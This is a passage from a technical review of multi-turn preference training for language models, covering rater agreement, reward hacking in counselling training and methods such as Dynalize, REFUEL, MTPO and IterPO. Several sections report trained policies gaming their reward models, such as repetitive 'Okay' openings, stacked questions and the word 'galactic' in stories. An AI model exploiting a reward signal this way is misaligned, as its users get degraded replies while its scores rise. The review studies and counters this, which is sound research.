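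How much people agree depends heavily on what they have to judge. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) asked three clinicians to judge conversations with simulated users in crisis. The clinicians' agreement (κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.64 on specific criteria for the final reply, such as whether it offered a suitable crisis service. It was only about 0.03 on how safe each turn was in the same conversations, and Rein and colleagues discarded those labels. A κ near zero can exaggerate disagreement if almost every turn gets the same label. On criteria about moralising, for example, the clinicians gave the same verdict 86 per cent of the time, yet κ was 0.21.

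The three therapists who checked 200 pairs from *PRMB* all made the same choice in 84 per cent of them. That task was easier because they compared only the next reply and one option had a deliberate fault. Chen and colleagues raised agreement by 5 to 10 percentage points with a structured rating procedure. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled every turn and all agreed on only about a quarter of the items. Judge models were less accurate where people disagreed.

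Raters also disagree for reasons other than length. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 single replies. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as a minimum, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they described different priorities: safety, keeping the person engaged, and cultural context. More ratings would reduce random error, but averaging these views may describe care that none of the psychiatrists would recommend.

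### When a policy trains against the score

Baldo and colleagues at the health technology company Sword Health trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, to write a counsellor's next reply. They trained it for 200 steps with a variant of GRPO, and in each step it wrote 16 replies to each of 32 conversation histories. A proprietary Bradley–Terry reward model, trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, scored the replies.

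They measured quality with *MindEval*, which also comes from Sword Health. A language model plays one of 50 patients with detailed life stories, the policy plays the counsellor, and a judge model rates the finished conversation from 1 to 6 on each of five criteria: clinical accuracy, professional conduct, response to what the patient says, the therapeutic relationship, and communication problems typical of AI. To save money, the team used GLM 5.2 as both patient and judge. The table includes a second run with Dynalize, a method that adds penalties during training.

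| Training | Best MindEval score | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the MindEval score rose at first and then fell. About half of the fall came from the criterion for AI-typical communication, which covers formulaic and repetitive replies and dropped from 3.29 to 2.52. The share of replies opening with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60 per cent. Many replies also asked several questions at once or offered the patient a menu of options.

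Starting a reply with "Okay" is harmless unless the policy does it repeatedly. The reward model could hardly detect this repetition because it scored one reply at a time, after a recorded history that the policy hadn't written.

Dynalize looks for such habits while training is under way:

1. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent replies with their scores and searches for bad habits among the replies that training is reinforcing.
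2. It can add one new penalty at a time, as a written description of the habit. It needs examples from at least two groups of replies, and a further check rejects penalties that duplicate existing ones.
3. A smaller language model compares every reply with the current list.
4. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled replies trigger it.

The new reward is the old one minus half a point for each penalty:

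r_new(x, y) = r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of penalties that y triggers)

Suppose one reply scores 1.4 but triggers two penalties totalling 1.0, while a plainer reply scores 0.9 and triggers none. The first reply's reward drops to 0.4, so training now favours the plainer one. The list of penalties consists of written criteria, like a rubric, but it grows in response to what the policy does.

The team found 20 penalties for counselling. One of them, for conversational filler such as "Okay, so", was added at step 47. Until a penalty explicitly covered these openings, they spread just as they had without Dynalize, so the method can correct a habit only after it has appeared. At the end of training without penalties, over 90 per cent of replies showed at least one of the 20 penalised habits, and the average reply showed more than four. With Dynalize, the average was below two.

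Creative writing showed a similar pattern with a different, publicly available reward model. Without penalties, the policy's score on a 100-point benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8, and almost all its stories eventually contained the word "galactic". With Dynalize, the score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5.

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations, which could have favoured Dynalize. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models rate the same conversations. In both sets of ratings, quality declined without penalties, by 0.31 and 0.54 points from the peak to step 200, and Dynalize finished 0.52 and 0.70 points ahead.

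The simulated patients may still have affected the results. Pombal and colleagues report that psychologists found such patients too open and too ready to accept suggestions, although a different model played the patient in that study. No clinicians rated the conversations from these training runs, and psychologists had agreed only weakly when they rated MindEval conversations. The scores are therefore better evidence that quality fell than of how far it fell. The spread of "Okay" is firmer evidence of a distorted style, since measuring it only requires counting opening words.

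### Longer rollouts and a retrained reward model

A policy might do better if it had to continue its own conversations. The history would then be full of replies that start with "Okay", and the reward model could give the next one a lower score. To test this, Baldo and colleagues let the policy write up to four replies per conversation, with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash as the patient. The reward model scored each reply in context, and the average score was the reward for the whole conversation.

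The result was much the same. Without penalties, MindEval scores rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, but with Dynalize the scores stayed high. Some of the habits also returned, including stacked questions and questions with ready-made options.

Longer practice conversations thus failed to make up for the weaknesses of this reward model. But the model still scored one reply at a time, and averaging those scores is not the same as judging the whole conversation. A reward model trained on comparisons of complete conversations might behave differently. Four replies are also few for a counselling session. In the original MindEval tests, 12 models that had not been trained against this reward model did considerably worse when conversations grew from 20 to 40 messages.

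Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They used replies from the first training run to make about 15,000 new pairs. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and scored high with the old reward model, while the rejected reply to the same history triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original training examples and trained a new reward model.

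The new reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61 per cent, compared with 78.48 before. When they trained a new policy against it, the MindEval score again rose and then fell as the reward increased. The accuracy figures don't show whether the reward model had learned to reject the 20 habits, because testing that would require a test set with examples of them.

Baldo and colleagues describe the exploits found with the new reward model as mostly different from the earlier ones. Some were new, such as curt goodbyes, but at least six of the 15 penalties from this run cover habits already on the first list, including stacked questions, long explanations of a technique and repeating the patient's words before asking something. The retraining had apparently failed to remove some old weaknesses.

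The way Baldo and colleagues built the pairs may have contributed, because every preferred reply needed a high score from the old reward model, so the new one could inherit its other biases. The new labels also came from language models, not psychologists. They retrained only once, in one domain, whereas Anthropic and Meta repeatedly collected fresh human comparisons as their policies changed. The result is evidence against a one-time repair, but it leaves open how well repeated rounds with new human judgements would work.

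## Why is it not enough to train the last reply of recorded conversations?

Even if a reward model scored every reply correctly, training only the last reply would still ignore how that reply affects the rest of the conversation, and it would use histories that the model being trained didn't write.

### What last-turn training does

With DPO, last-turn training uses the usual loss, with the history up to the user's final message, s_H, in place of the prompt x:

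L = −log σ( β log[π(A|s_H) / π_ref(A|s_H)] − β log[π(B|s_H) / π_ref(B|s_H)] )

The earlier replies serve only as input, and no term in the loss raises or lowers their probability. The history stays the same whether final replies A and B come from the recording or the policy generates new ones.

Developers can get more training examples from a conversation by cutting it at every turn. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open language model, turns a conversation with n replies into n training examples, each with the recorded history up to that point. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Arora, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with about 300 hours of telephone calls between people. This trains a reply at every turn, but treats each reply as if the conversation ended there.

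### The best next reply may not be the best move

The example of the user who wants a flight to Portland illustrates the first fault. If the assistant books a flight to Portland, Oregon, without asking, the final score is 1 if the guess is right and 0.2 if it's wrong. Asking which Portland the user means usually leads to a final score of 0.9. Suppose a preference model is given only the first reply and scores the booking 0.8 and the question 0.4.

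| First reply | Score of the reply alone | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Books a flight to Oregon | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| Asks which Portland | 0.4 | 0.86 |

In last-turn training, the booking leads by 0.4, so guesses like it become more common. By the end of the conversation, however, the question leads by about 0.1. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would repeat the same misleading preference. With these numbers, booking at once is better if more than 82 per cent of users mean Oregon, but a score for the first reply alone doesn't reflect what happens to users who mean somewhere else.

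Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary preference data teaches models to guess in this way. They tested a remedy on factual questions, many of them ambiguous. A model wrote six clarifying questions for each one. Simulated users answered each clarifying question, the model gave its final answers, and the researchers ranked the clarifying questions by how many users got the answer they wanted. They then trained with DPO on these rankings. For comparison, they trained on rankings from a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The table gives F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the system's answers and the ones users wanted.

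| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| DPO with single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| DPO with outcome one exchange later | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Looking one exchange ahead helped all three models. But the rankings in this test compared clarifying questions with each other, so the result shows that the single-turn reward model picked less useful questions, not that it preferred guesses. The outcome labels also used the known right answers, which the reward model didn't have. Another look-ahead method, which measured how probable the right answers became, scored 27.2 with Llama 2, below the single-turn reward model.

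In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues let the Llama 2 model choose whether to ask a question before answering. It answered directly 44 per cent of the time and scored 24.3. A model that never asked scored 21.1, and the one that always asked scored 32.8.

### Histories the model didn't write

The second fault is distribution shift. In use, a model has to continue from its own replies, including its mistakes. If the recorded replies were good, the training data contains few examples of how to recover from a bad one.

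Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a limit on how far this can go. Let ε_i be the average difference between the new policy's reply probabilities and those of the policy that wrote the data, at turn i, and let R be the largest possible reward at any turn. The total rewards of the two policies then differ by at most

R · (H·ε₀ + (H − 1)·ε₁ + … + 1·ε_{H−1})

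The first difference counts H times because changing the first reply also changes the history at every later turn. If all the ε's are equal, the limit is 15Rε for five turns and 55Rε for ten, so it grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.

Wang and colleagues conclude that errors compound quadratically, but their result is an upper limit that covers improvements as well as losses. It also assumes a reward at every turn. If the only reward comes at the end, the same argument gives a limit of R times the sum of the ε's, which grows in proportion to the conversation's length. The theorem shows that recorded histories can become unrepresentative, but experiments are needed to measure how much damage this does.

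Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how a model's own errors affect its later turns. They gave each model a list that paired words with numbers. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added correctly, even when the previous total was wrong. They then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share contained errors.

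The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at that turn when the history had no errors, but they still got worse as errors increased. In contrast, the accuracy of Qwen3 models that reason before answering stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had taught these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern, or that removing the reasoning behind earlier answers from the history helped. Distribution shift may matter less for current reasoning models, at least in tasks as simple as this one.

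Similar errors occur in real conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for code that plots data with one method, UMAP, and later asks for code that uses another, t-SNE. The model carries over a setting that suited only UMAP, which introduces a bug. When its earlier reply is removed from the history, the model writes correct code.

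### How REFUEL works

REFUEL, the method that Gao and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, addresses both faults. It trains replies at every turn for their effect on the final reward, and it uses histories that the current policy helped to write. Each training example takes four steps:

1. The policy talks to a simulated user for H turns, where H is a random number from one to five.
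2. The program picks a random turn h, goes back to the history s_h, and has the policy write a second reply, y′, next to the original reply y.
3. The policy and the simulated user continue from y′ until turn H.
4. A reward model scores both complete conversations.

The first conversation's reward is one random draw whose average is the Q-value of y, and the second conversation's reward is a draw for y′. Their difference is therefore an unbiased estimate of the difference in Q-values:

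E[r(s_{H+1}) − r(s′_{H+1})] = Q(s_h, y) − Q(s_h, y′)

Next, this difference has to become an update. Like other preference methods, REFUEL looks for a policy that earns more without moving too far, but it measures the distance from the latest policy, π_t. For a given history s, it maximises

E[Q(s, y)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

A larger η allows a larger step, so 1/η plays the part of β in DPO. To find the best policy, define

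π*(y|s) = π_t(y|s) · exp(η Q(s, y)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

(1/η) · log Z(s) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π*. Taking the logarithm of the definition and solving for Q gives

Q(s, y) = (1/η) · ( log Z(s) + log[π*(y|s) / π_t(y|s)] )

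As in DPO's derivation, Z(s) is the same for both replies because they share a history, so it cancels when we subtract:

Q(s, y) − Q(s, y′) = (1/η) · ( log[π*(y|s) / π_t(y|s)] − log[π*(y′|s) / π_t(y′|s)] )

The cancellation works at turn five as well as at turn one because the program returned to exactly the same history. Gao and colleagues replace the unknown Q-values with the observed rewards and train the policy to make the two sides match:

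loss = ( (1/η) · (log[π(y|s) / π_t(y|s)] − log[π(y′|s) / π_t(y′|s)]) − (r − r′) )²

Noisy rewards are valid here because the prediction that minimises the average squared error is the average of the target, and that average is the true difference in Q-values.

Suppose the two conversations end with rewards of 0.9 and 0.4, and η is 1. Before the update π equals π_t, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25. The loss reaches zero when the difference between the logarithms is 0.5. If the two replies were equally likely before, the first must become e^0.5 (about 1.65) times as likely as the second. The first then has about 62 per cent of their combined probability and the second 38. With η at 2, the split would be 73 to 27. The right value of η depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Gao and colleagues used 100 in their first round of training and 10 in their second.

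The size of the reward difference matters, not only which conversation won. In the flight example, if we play out one conversation after each reply, the one that starts with the booking gets the higher reward 71.5 per cent of the time, usually by 0.1, but falls short by 0.7 when it loses. A method that records only the winner would learn to book, while REFUEL's targets average −0.095, so it would learn to ask the question. This advantage depends on a reward model whose scores reflect how much better one conversation is than another.

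### What the theory promises

Gao and colleagues prove that after T rounds at least one of the policies comes close to any rival policy that the training data covers. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall in expected reward is at most

H/√T + H · √(C_s · C_y · ε)

Here ε is the average squared error in predicting the differences in Q-values. C_y is the largest ratio of the rival's probability of giving a reply to the trained policy's, and C_s is the same ratio for reaching a history. With the other terms fixed, the limit grows in proportion to the length of the conversation. Wang and colleagues describe a parallel in imitation learning, where errors can grow with the square of the length if the learner sees only an expert's histories, but only linearly if the expert corrects the learner on the learner's own histories.

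But the other terms may not stay fixed. If the rival is twice as likely to give each of nine replies, it is 512 times as likely to reach the history they produce. The square root of C_s is then about 23 at turn ten, up from 4 at turn five. The proof also assumes that the first policy chooses replies uniformly at random, which no language model does. The proof explains why training on a policy's own histories should help, but it doesn't predict how well REFUEL will do in a long conversation.

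### Which fault costs more?

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning tasks. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the user. GPT-4 compared each trained model's conversations with those of the original 8B model on 500 test prompts, so a score of 50 per cent means no improvement.

They also trained models with REBEL, their earlier method, which uses the same kind of loss for single replies. These models let us examine each fault separately. In all four rows of the table, the policy wrote the competing replies itself.

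| Turns trained | Histories | Average over five turns | Turn five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | recorded | 51.5% | 48.4% |
| Last only | the policy's own | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| All | recorded | 54.2% | 54.6% |
| All (REFUEL, round one) | the policy's own | 56.3% | 59.4% |

Training all turns and using the policy's own histories each add between two and three points on average over the five turns, whether or not the other is used. At turn five, the histories seem to matter more. Using the policy's own histories adds 9.4 points when only the last turn is trained, while training all turns adds 6.2 points with recorded histories and only 1.6 with the policy's own.

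With 500 conversations, each of these percentages has a margin of error of about four points, so the 1.6-point difference could easily be chance. The averages are more convincing because both remedies also raised them under DPO and under a third algorithm, RLOO.

A difference in conversation length also weakens the comparison of histories. Of the recorded examples, 54 per cent had one turn and only about 3 per cent had five, whereas the policy's own conversations were spread evenly, with 20 per cent at each length. Models trained on the policy's conversations therefore saw about six times as many five-turn examples, which could explain some of their lead at turn five regardless of who wrote the histories. A fairer test would use recorded conversations with the same mix of lengths.

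A second experiment took the user's questions from existing datasets, in a fixed order, whatever the model replied. On Anthropic's conversations, REFUEL won 82.8 per cent of comparisons and the three alternatives won 78.6 to 80.2. On UltraInteract, REFUEL won 79.6 per cent, against 70.4 for last-turn training on recorded histories and 73.4 for last-turn training on histories the policy generated itself. Training all turns corrects the short-sightedness of last-turn training, but doing so on recorded histories won only 34.4 per cent, far worse than no training. The same thing happened with RLOO, so the problem isn't specific to one algorithm, but its cause is unclear.

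### An 8B model against a 70B model

Gao and colleagues report that their 8B model outperforms Llama-3.1-70B in long conversations. The win rates against the untrained 8B model show where this holds:

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |
| REFUEL 8B, round one | 54.6 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
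| REFUEL 8B, round two | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

The 70B model is well ahead for the first two turns and on average. REFUEL leads at the fourth and fifth turns by three to four points, which is about the margin of error. Its scores tend to rise over the conversation while the larger model's fall, and this pattern is stronger evidence than the lead at any single turn. No conversation went beyond five turns, so it is unknown whether the trend continues.

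The test conditions may also have favoured the 8B model. Its training used the same simulated user as the test, while the 70B model had not been trained for this setting. The simulated user's only instruction was to ask another question, so it couldn't simulate someone losing patience and leaving. GPT-4 was the only judge of the conversations.

A sample conversation suggests that training a model on histories it generated itself doesn't guarantee that it will correct its errors. The user asks how many square tiles will cover a floor of 8 m 47 cm by 7 m 77 cm. Gao and colleagues point out that REFUEL's model, unlike the others, avoids repeating calculations. But its first reply wrongly converts 7 m 77 cm to 877 centimetres, and all four later replies use the resulting area without checking it.

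### The case for last-turn training

Last-turn training remains common. *Olmo 3* (2025), which presents a family of open models, uses multi-turn preference pairs that differ only in the last turn. This is meant to avoid ambiguity about which turn made one conversation better than the other, a problem the next section discusses.

Last-turn training also takes much less computation. With newly generated replies, each example needs two replies from the policy and no simulated user. For a five-turn REFUEL example, the policy generates eight replies on average and the simulated user generates six messages after the opening prompt. For twenty turns, these numbers rise to about 30 and 29. The reward is also less noisy in last-turn training because no later messages come between the reply and its score.

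In many conversations, it may not matter much who wrote the earlier replies. Huang and colleagues estimate that 36.4 per cent of follow-up messages in real chats make sense on their own. In their tests, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often left the quality of the next reply unchanged or improved it. Graf and colleagues used GPT-4's replies as the history in their benchmark, then repeated some of the tests with replies from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The scores of six versions of Olmo 3 7B changed by at most two points, and their ranking hardly changed. However, every user message in that benchmark is complete in itself, so a poor earlier reply can do less harm than in a task where each step builds on the last.

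New histories can also be worse than recorded ones if the simulated user behaves unrealistically. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on recorded histories, on conversations with an ordinary simulated user, and on conversations with a simulated user that had learned from example dialogues.

| Training | Maths tutoring (accuracy) | Document editing (overlap with target text) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded histories | 85.0 | 33.8 |
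| Ordinary simulated user | 89.3 | 26.1 |
| Trained simulated user | 91.5 | 34.6 |

Training with the ordinary simulated user helped in mathematics, although accuracy varied by several points between the three runs. In document editing, the model trained this way scored well below the one trained on recorded histories, and even below the untrained model's 32.2.

One compromise is to use fresh histories but still train only the last reply. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), the current model writes all the replies in the dialogue, but only its final answer counts towards the loss. A frozen copy of the original model receives the user's complete request as a single prompt. Training moves the current model's token probabilities towards the copy's at each point in the answer. This trains the model to answer after its own earlier replies, but it doesn't train it to write better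 ones. The method also works only if the request fits into one prompt. A company with a deployed chatbot can instead take its histories from recent conversations with users, as Meta did in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026).

Last-turn training on such histories may be enough under three conditions. The histories have to come from the current policy or a close predecessor, so developers must replace them as the policy changes. The examples have to stop at many different turns and include enough long conversations. The score for the next reply has to rank replies in the same order as their Q-values, which is plausible when the user asks a series of separate questions or can easily fix a mistake. This third condition fails for a booking that is expensive to undo, even if the history is recent.

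## How can a verdict on a whole conversation be traced to single turns?

To train a model's early replies for their effect on a conversation, a developer has to work out how much each one contributed to the final score. This is difficult because chance events later in the conversation can also change the score, such as the user bringing up something new at turn six or the model making an unrelated mistake at turn eight.

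Suppose we want to know which of two replies to the same message is better. We can continue the conversation from each reply to the end and compare the final scores. If each of the H remaining turns adds independent noise of variance σ², one score has variance Hσ² and the difference between the two has variance 2Hσ². Over n such pairs, the average difference has a standard error of √(2Hσ²/n). For a true difference δ to equal two standard errors, we need

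n = 8Hσ²/δ²

With σ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the comparison takes 32 pairs for one turn and 320 for ten. A test with that many pairs would still miss the difference about half the time, and detecting it four times out of five takes about twice as many. Comparing two replies at every turn of a ten-turn conversation would take 32 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 1,760 pairs.

The formula assumes that noise keeps adding up, but if the final score is either 0 or 1, its variance can't exceed 0.25, however long the conversation. Even so, one reply among many may change that score only slightly. If it raises the chance of success by five percentage points, the same test can take 800 pairs. A model can learn from similar replies in thousands of conversations, so training doesn't have to measure every reply separately, but with more noise it still needs more conversations.

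### When every turn gets the same credit

Basic GRPO gives every turn the advantage of the whole conversation. In a hypothetical ten-turn conversation, the policy has a 50% chance of giving a good reply at each turn, and the final reward is the number of good replies. The average reward over a large group of such conversations is about five.

When the reply at turn three is good, there is a 25 per cent chance that at most three of the other nine replies are good. The total is then below five, and training makes the good reply less likely. There is another 25 per cent chance that the total is exactly five, in which case the reply gets no credit. A bad reply at turn three gets a positive advantage 25 per cent of the time.

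These errors average out over many conversations. A good reply has an average advantage of +0.5 and a bad one −0.5, so GRPO still pushes the policy in the right direction. But it learns slowly, and more slowly as conversations get longer.

### Comparing whole conversations

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Lang and colleagues, 2024) introduces multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), which learns from comparisons of complete conversations. It treats training as a game that the policy plays against itself. The policy generates two conversations from the same opening, and a preference model estimates how likely the first is to be judged better. The goal is a *Nash equilibrium*, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, leaving aside the KL penalty. Such a policy exists even if people's preferences are cyclic, with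 A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

At each history, MTPO updates the probability of a reply y as follows:

new probability ∝ μ(y)^(αη) · π(y)^(1−αη) · e^(ηQ(y))

Here π is the current policy, μ is the starting model, α is the strength of the KL penalty and η is the step size. Q is the chance that the finished conversation beats one from the current policy, minus the penalty. Suppose two replies are equally likely under both π and μ, their Q-values are 0.6 and 0.4, and η is 2. The update then makes the first reply about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as likely as the second.

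The comparison still gives only one verdict per pair of conversations. To trace that verdict to single turns, Shani and colleagues train a *critic*, which works like PPO's value function but predicts the result once per turn instead of at every token.

MTPO provably converges to the equilibrium. The upper bound on the remaining KL divergence is inversely proportional to the number of updates, but in the worst case it grows with the cube of the number of turns, so doubling the number of turns could require eight times as many updates. The proof assumes exact Q-values and that the policy can be adjusted separately for every conversation history, which isn't possible with a language model.

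In the main experiment, Education Dialogue, a teacher explains a topic to a student who prefers a certain way of learning, such as discussion. The teacher doesn't know this preference at the start. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote example dialogues, and small T5 models learned to play both roles from them. Gemini also provided the preference labels and judged 1,000 finished conversations per comparison. The table shows how often the first method won. "Multi-turn RLHF" uses the same kind of update as MTPO, but with a fixed Bradley–Terry reward for the whole conversation. MTPO-τ is a variant that trains with a blend of the current policy and the starting model.

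| Comparison | 770M model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 72% | 93–95% |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 71% | 86% |

The second row gives a range because two entries for the same comparison differ slightly. For the smaller model, moving from single replies to whole conversations helped only a little without MTPO's self-play.

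Another baseline continued the conversation to its end from each reply before comparing the replies, which should give the right preference for the policy that generates the later turns. With a smaller judge model, it did no better than a baseline that judged the replies directly, which won 51.5 per cent of the comparisons between the two baselines. Shani and colleagues point out that such estimates become biased once training changes the policy, so a developer may have to keep updating the credit for each turn during training.

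In a second test, Car Dealer, a model tries to sell a car for as much as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the true sale price scored 58.4, and MTPO scored 57.1 using only comparisons based on those prices. When the feedback came from models trained on preference data instead, MTPO scored 58.6 and multi-turn RLHF scored 53.2.

These experiments show that comparisons of whole conversations can train a policy, at least on narrow tasks with small models. Gemini wrote the dialogues, labelled the data and judged the results, so Education Dialogue measures agreement with Gemini rather than how much a student learns.

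*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (2025) also searches for an approximate Nash equilibrium, but its Q-function depends on the current history and reply in both conversations. A second version uses optimism, a technique from online learning, and has better theoretical guarantees.

### Learning the value of each reply

A developer can also put the whole problem of credit assignment into the reward model. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, describe a method, IterPO, that repeats four steps:

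1. Deploy the current policy and record a batch of conversations with their outcomes.
2. Label every reply with the final reward, reduced by 10 per cent for each turn between the reply and the end. If a deal is worth 1, a reply three turns earlier gets 0.9³, or 0.73.
3. Train a model to predict this label from the history and the reply. Its prediction is an estimate of the reply's Q-value.
4. Use this model as the reward in ordinary single-reply GRPO.

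*Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF*, an earlier version of the work, calls the method Iterative GRPO. In step 4, all the replies in a group share a history, so GRPO can compare them at any turn without continuing the conversation. With an accurate Q-function, GRPO would favour the question over the booking in the flight example.

Why should better single replies add up to a better conversation? Let W_k be the expected final score if the new policy writes the first k replies and the old policy writes the rest. W_0 is then the old policy's score and W_H the new policy's. Going from W_(k−1) to W_k changes only who writes reply k. The old policy takes over afterwards, so the old policy's Q-function gives exactly the value of that reply:

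W_k − W_(k−1) = E[Q(s_k, new policy's reply) − Q(s_k, old policy's reply)]

If the new policy's replies have an average Q-value at least as high as the old policy's at every history, none of these steps lowers the score, so W_H is at least W_0. The proof by Jiang and colleagues uses the same idea for discounted rewards.

In practice, the learned Q-function contains errors. If each Q-value is off by at most ε, the new policy is still guaranteed to improve when its gain according to the learned Q-function is more than 2ε at every history. Otherwise, the theory only limits how much worse the new policy can be. Errors of 0.01 could lower the true score by up to 0.2, assuming the 10 per cent discount, perfect optimisation and no KL penalty (the experiments also omitted this penalty).

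The experiments covered six kinds of negotiation, with Qwen-2.5-7B on both sides. In each of four rounds, the policy held 400 conversations and was then retrained. The table shows average discounted rewards in new scenarios over three runs. "One label per conversation" is KTO, which labels every reply good if the parties reached a deal and bad if they didn't. "Current turn only" is IterPO without credit for later turns.

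| Task | Untrained | One label per conversation | Current turn only | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling on Craigslist | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project agreement | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

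IterPO came first on five tasks, but much of its gain didn't depend on looking ahead. On Craigslist, the version limited to the current turn did almost as well. Looking ahead helped more when negotiations covered several issues, except in the camping task, where the simple labels worked best. The comparison with KTO isn't entirely fair, because KTO's labels didn't reflect how good a deal was.

The large gain on project agreements may exaggerate the policy's negotiating skill. The program that creates these scenarios makes the first option on every issue the best one for both parties, although each side is told that the other probably wants something different. A policy could therefore do well by always proposing the first options, and the new scenarios wouldn't reveal this because they follow the same pattern.

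A learned Q-function reduces noise by pooling similar conversations, but it can also introduce systematic errors. It is reliable only for the kinds of reply the policy has tried, and the policy may exploit its mistakes, as it may with any other reward model. IterPO limits this risk by collecting new conversations and training a new Q-function in every round. It also needs some early successes to learn from. Jiang and colleagues warn that very long or unpredictable conversations could make the Q-values harder to estimate.

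### How far back should credit reach?

In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a critic during training, as MTPO does. They studied the critic's predictions in 2,048 runs of a search agent, with about eight turns per run. In the median case, differences between turns accounted for 89.5 per cent of the variation in these predictions within a run. This supports treating the turn as the main unit of credit.

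Their method calculates a turn's advantage from the change in the critic's prediction, plus a reduced share of the next turn's advantage:

A_t = V_(t+1) − V_t + λA_(t+1)

V_t is the predicted final reward at the start of turn t, and after the last turn the actual reward replaces the prediction. With λ at 1, the sum simplifies to the final reward minus V_t, so each turn's advantage includes all the noise from later turns. With λ at 0, the advantage depends only on the change in the critic's prediction, which makes it less noisy, but errors in the critic's predictions make it wrong.

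An intermediate value of λ worked best. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult web searches, a 4B model solved 48.1 per cent of tasks with λ at 0.8, compared with 47.5 per cent at 0.6 and 46.4 per cent at 0.85. With λ at 0.8, a change ten turns later counts for about a tenth as much as an immediate one.

The complete method also beat GRPO (39.3 per cent) and ordinary PPO (40.9 per cent). A version that gave all the tokens in a turn the same credit reached only 41.8 per cent, so most of the improvement over PPO depended on distinguishing tokens within a turn. Each setting had a single training run, so the small differences between values of λ are uncertain.

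### Scoring progress after every reply

Measuring progress after each reply means that credit doesn't have to be inferred entirely from the end of the conversation. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for emotional support, where a user in distress talks to a model over many turns.

One argument against exact comparisons at every turn is that they are impractical. GRPO needs several replies to the same history, so a program would have to write several replies to the opening, several to each history that follows, and so on. With four replies each time, there would be 4^10, or about a million, different conversations after ten turns.

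The number grows exponentially only if every branch has to branch again. A program could instead follow one ten-turn conversation, try three other replies at each turn, and play each of them out to the end, which takes 165 extra replies. REFUEL takes even fewer because it tries one alternative at one random turn. Both methods provide only a few noisy samples per turn, so the problem in the variance calculation remains.

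Some methods for agents find steps where separate runs reach the same state and compare what happens next. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) notes that conversations with users who write free text rarely reach identical states. Its method has the model describe the state in writing, then groups turns whose descriptions match. This makes comparisons possible, but two conversations with the same description may still differ in ways that matter.

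MICA doesn't need matching histories. A judge model describes the user's unmet needs with three numbers, one each for cognitive, affective and proactive empathy. It updates them after every reply, and the goal is to bring all three to zero. The reward for a reply is the reduction in distance from that point:

r_t = φ_(t−1) − φ_t, where φ = √(x² + y² + z²)

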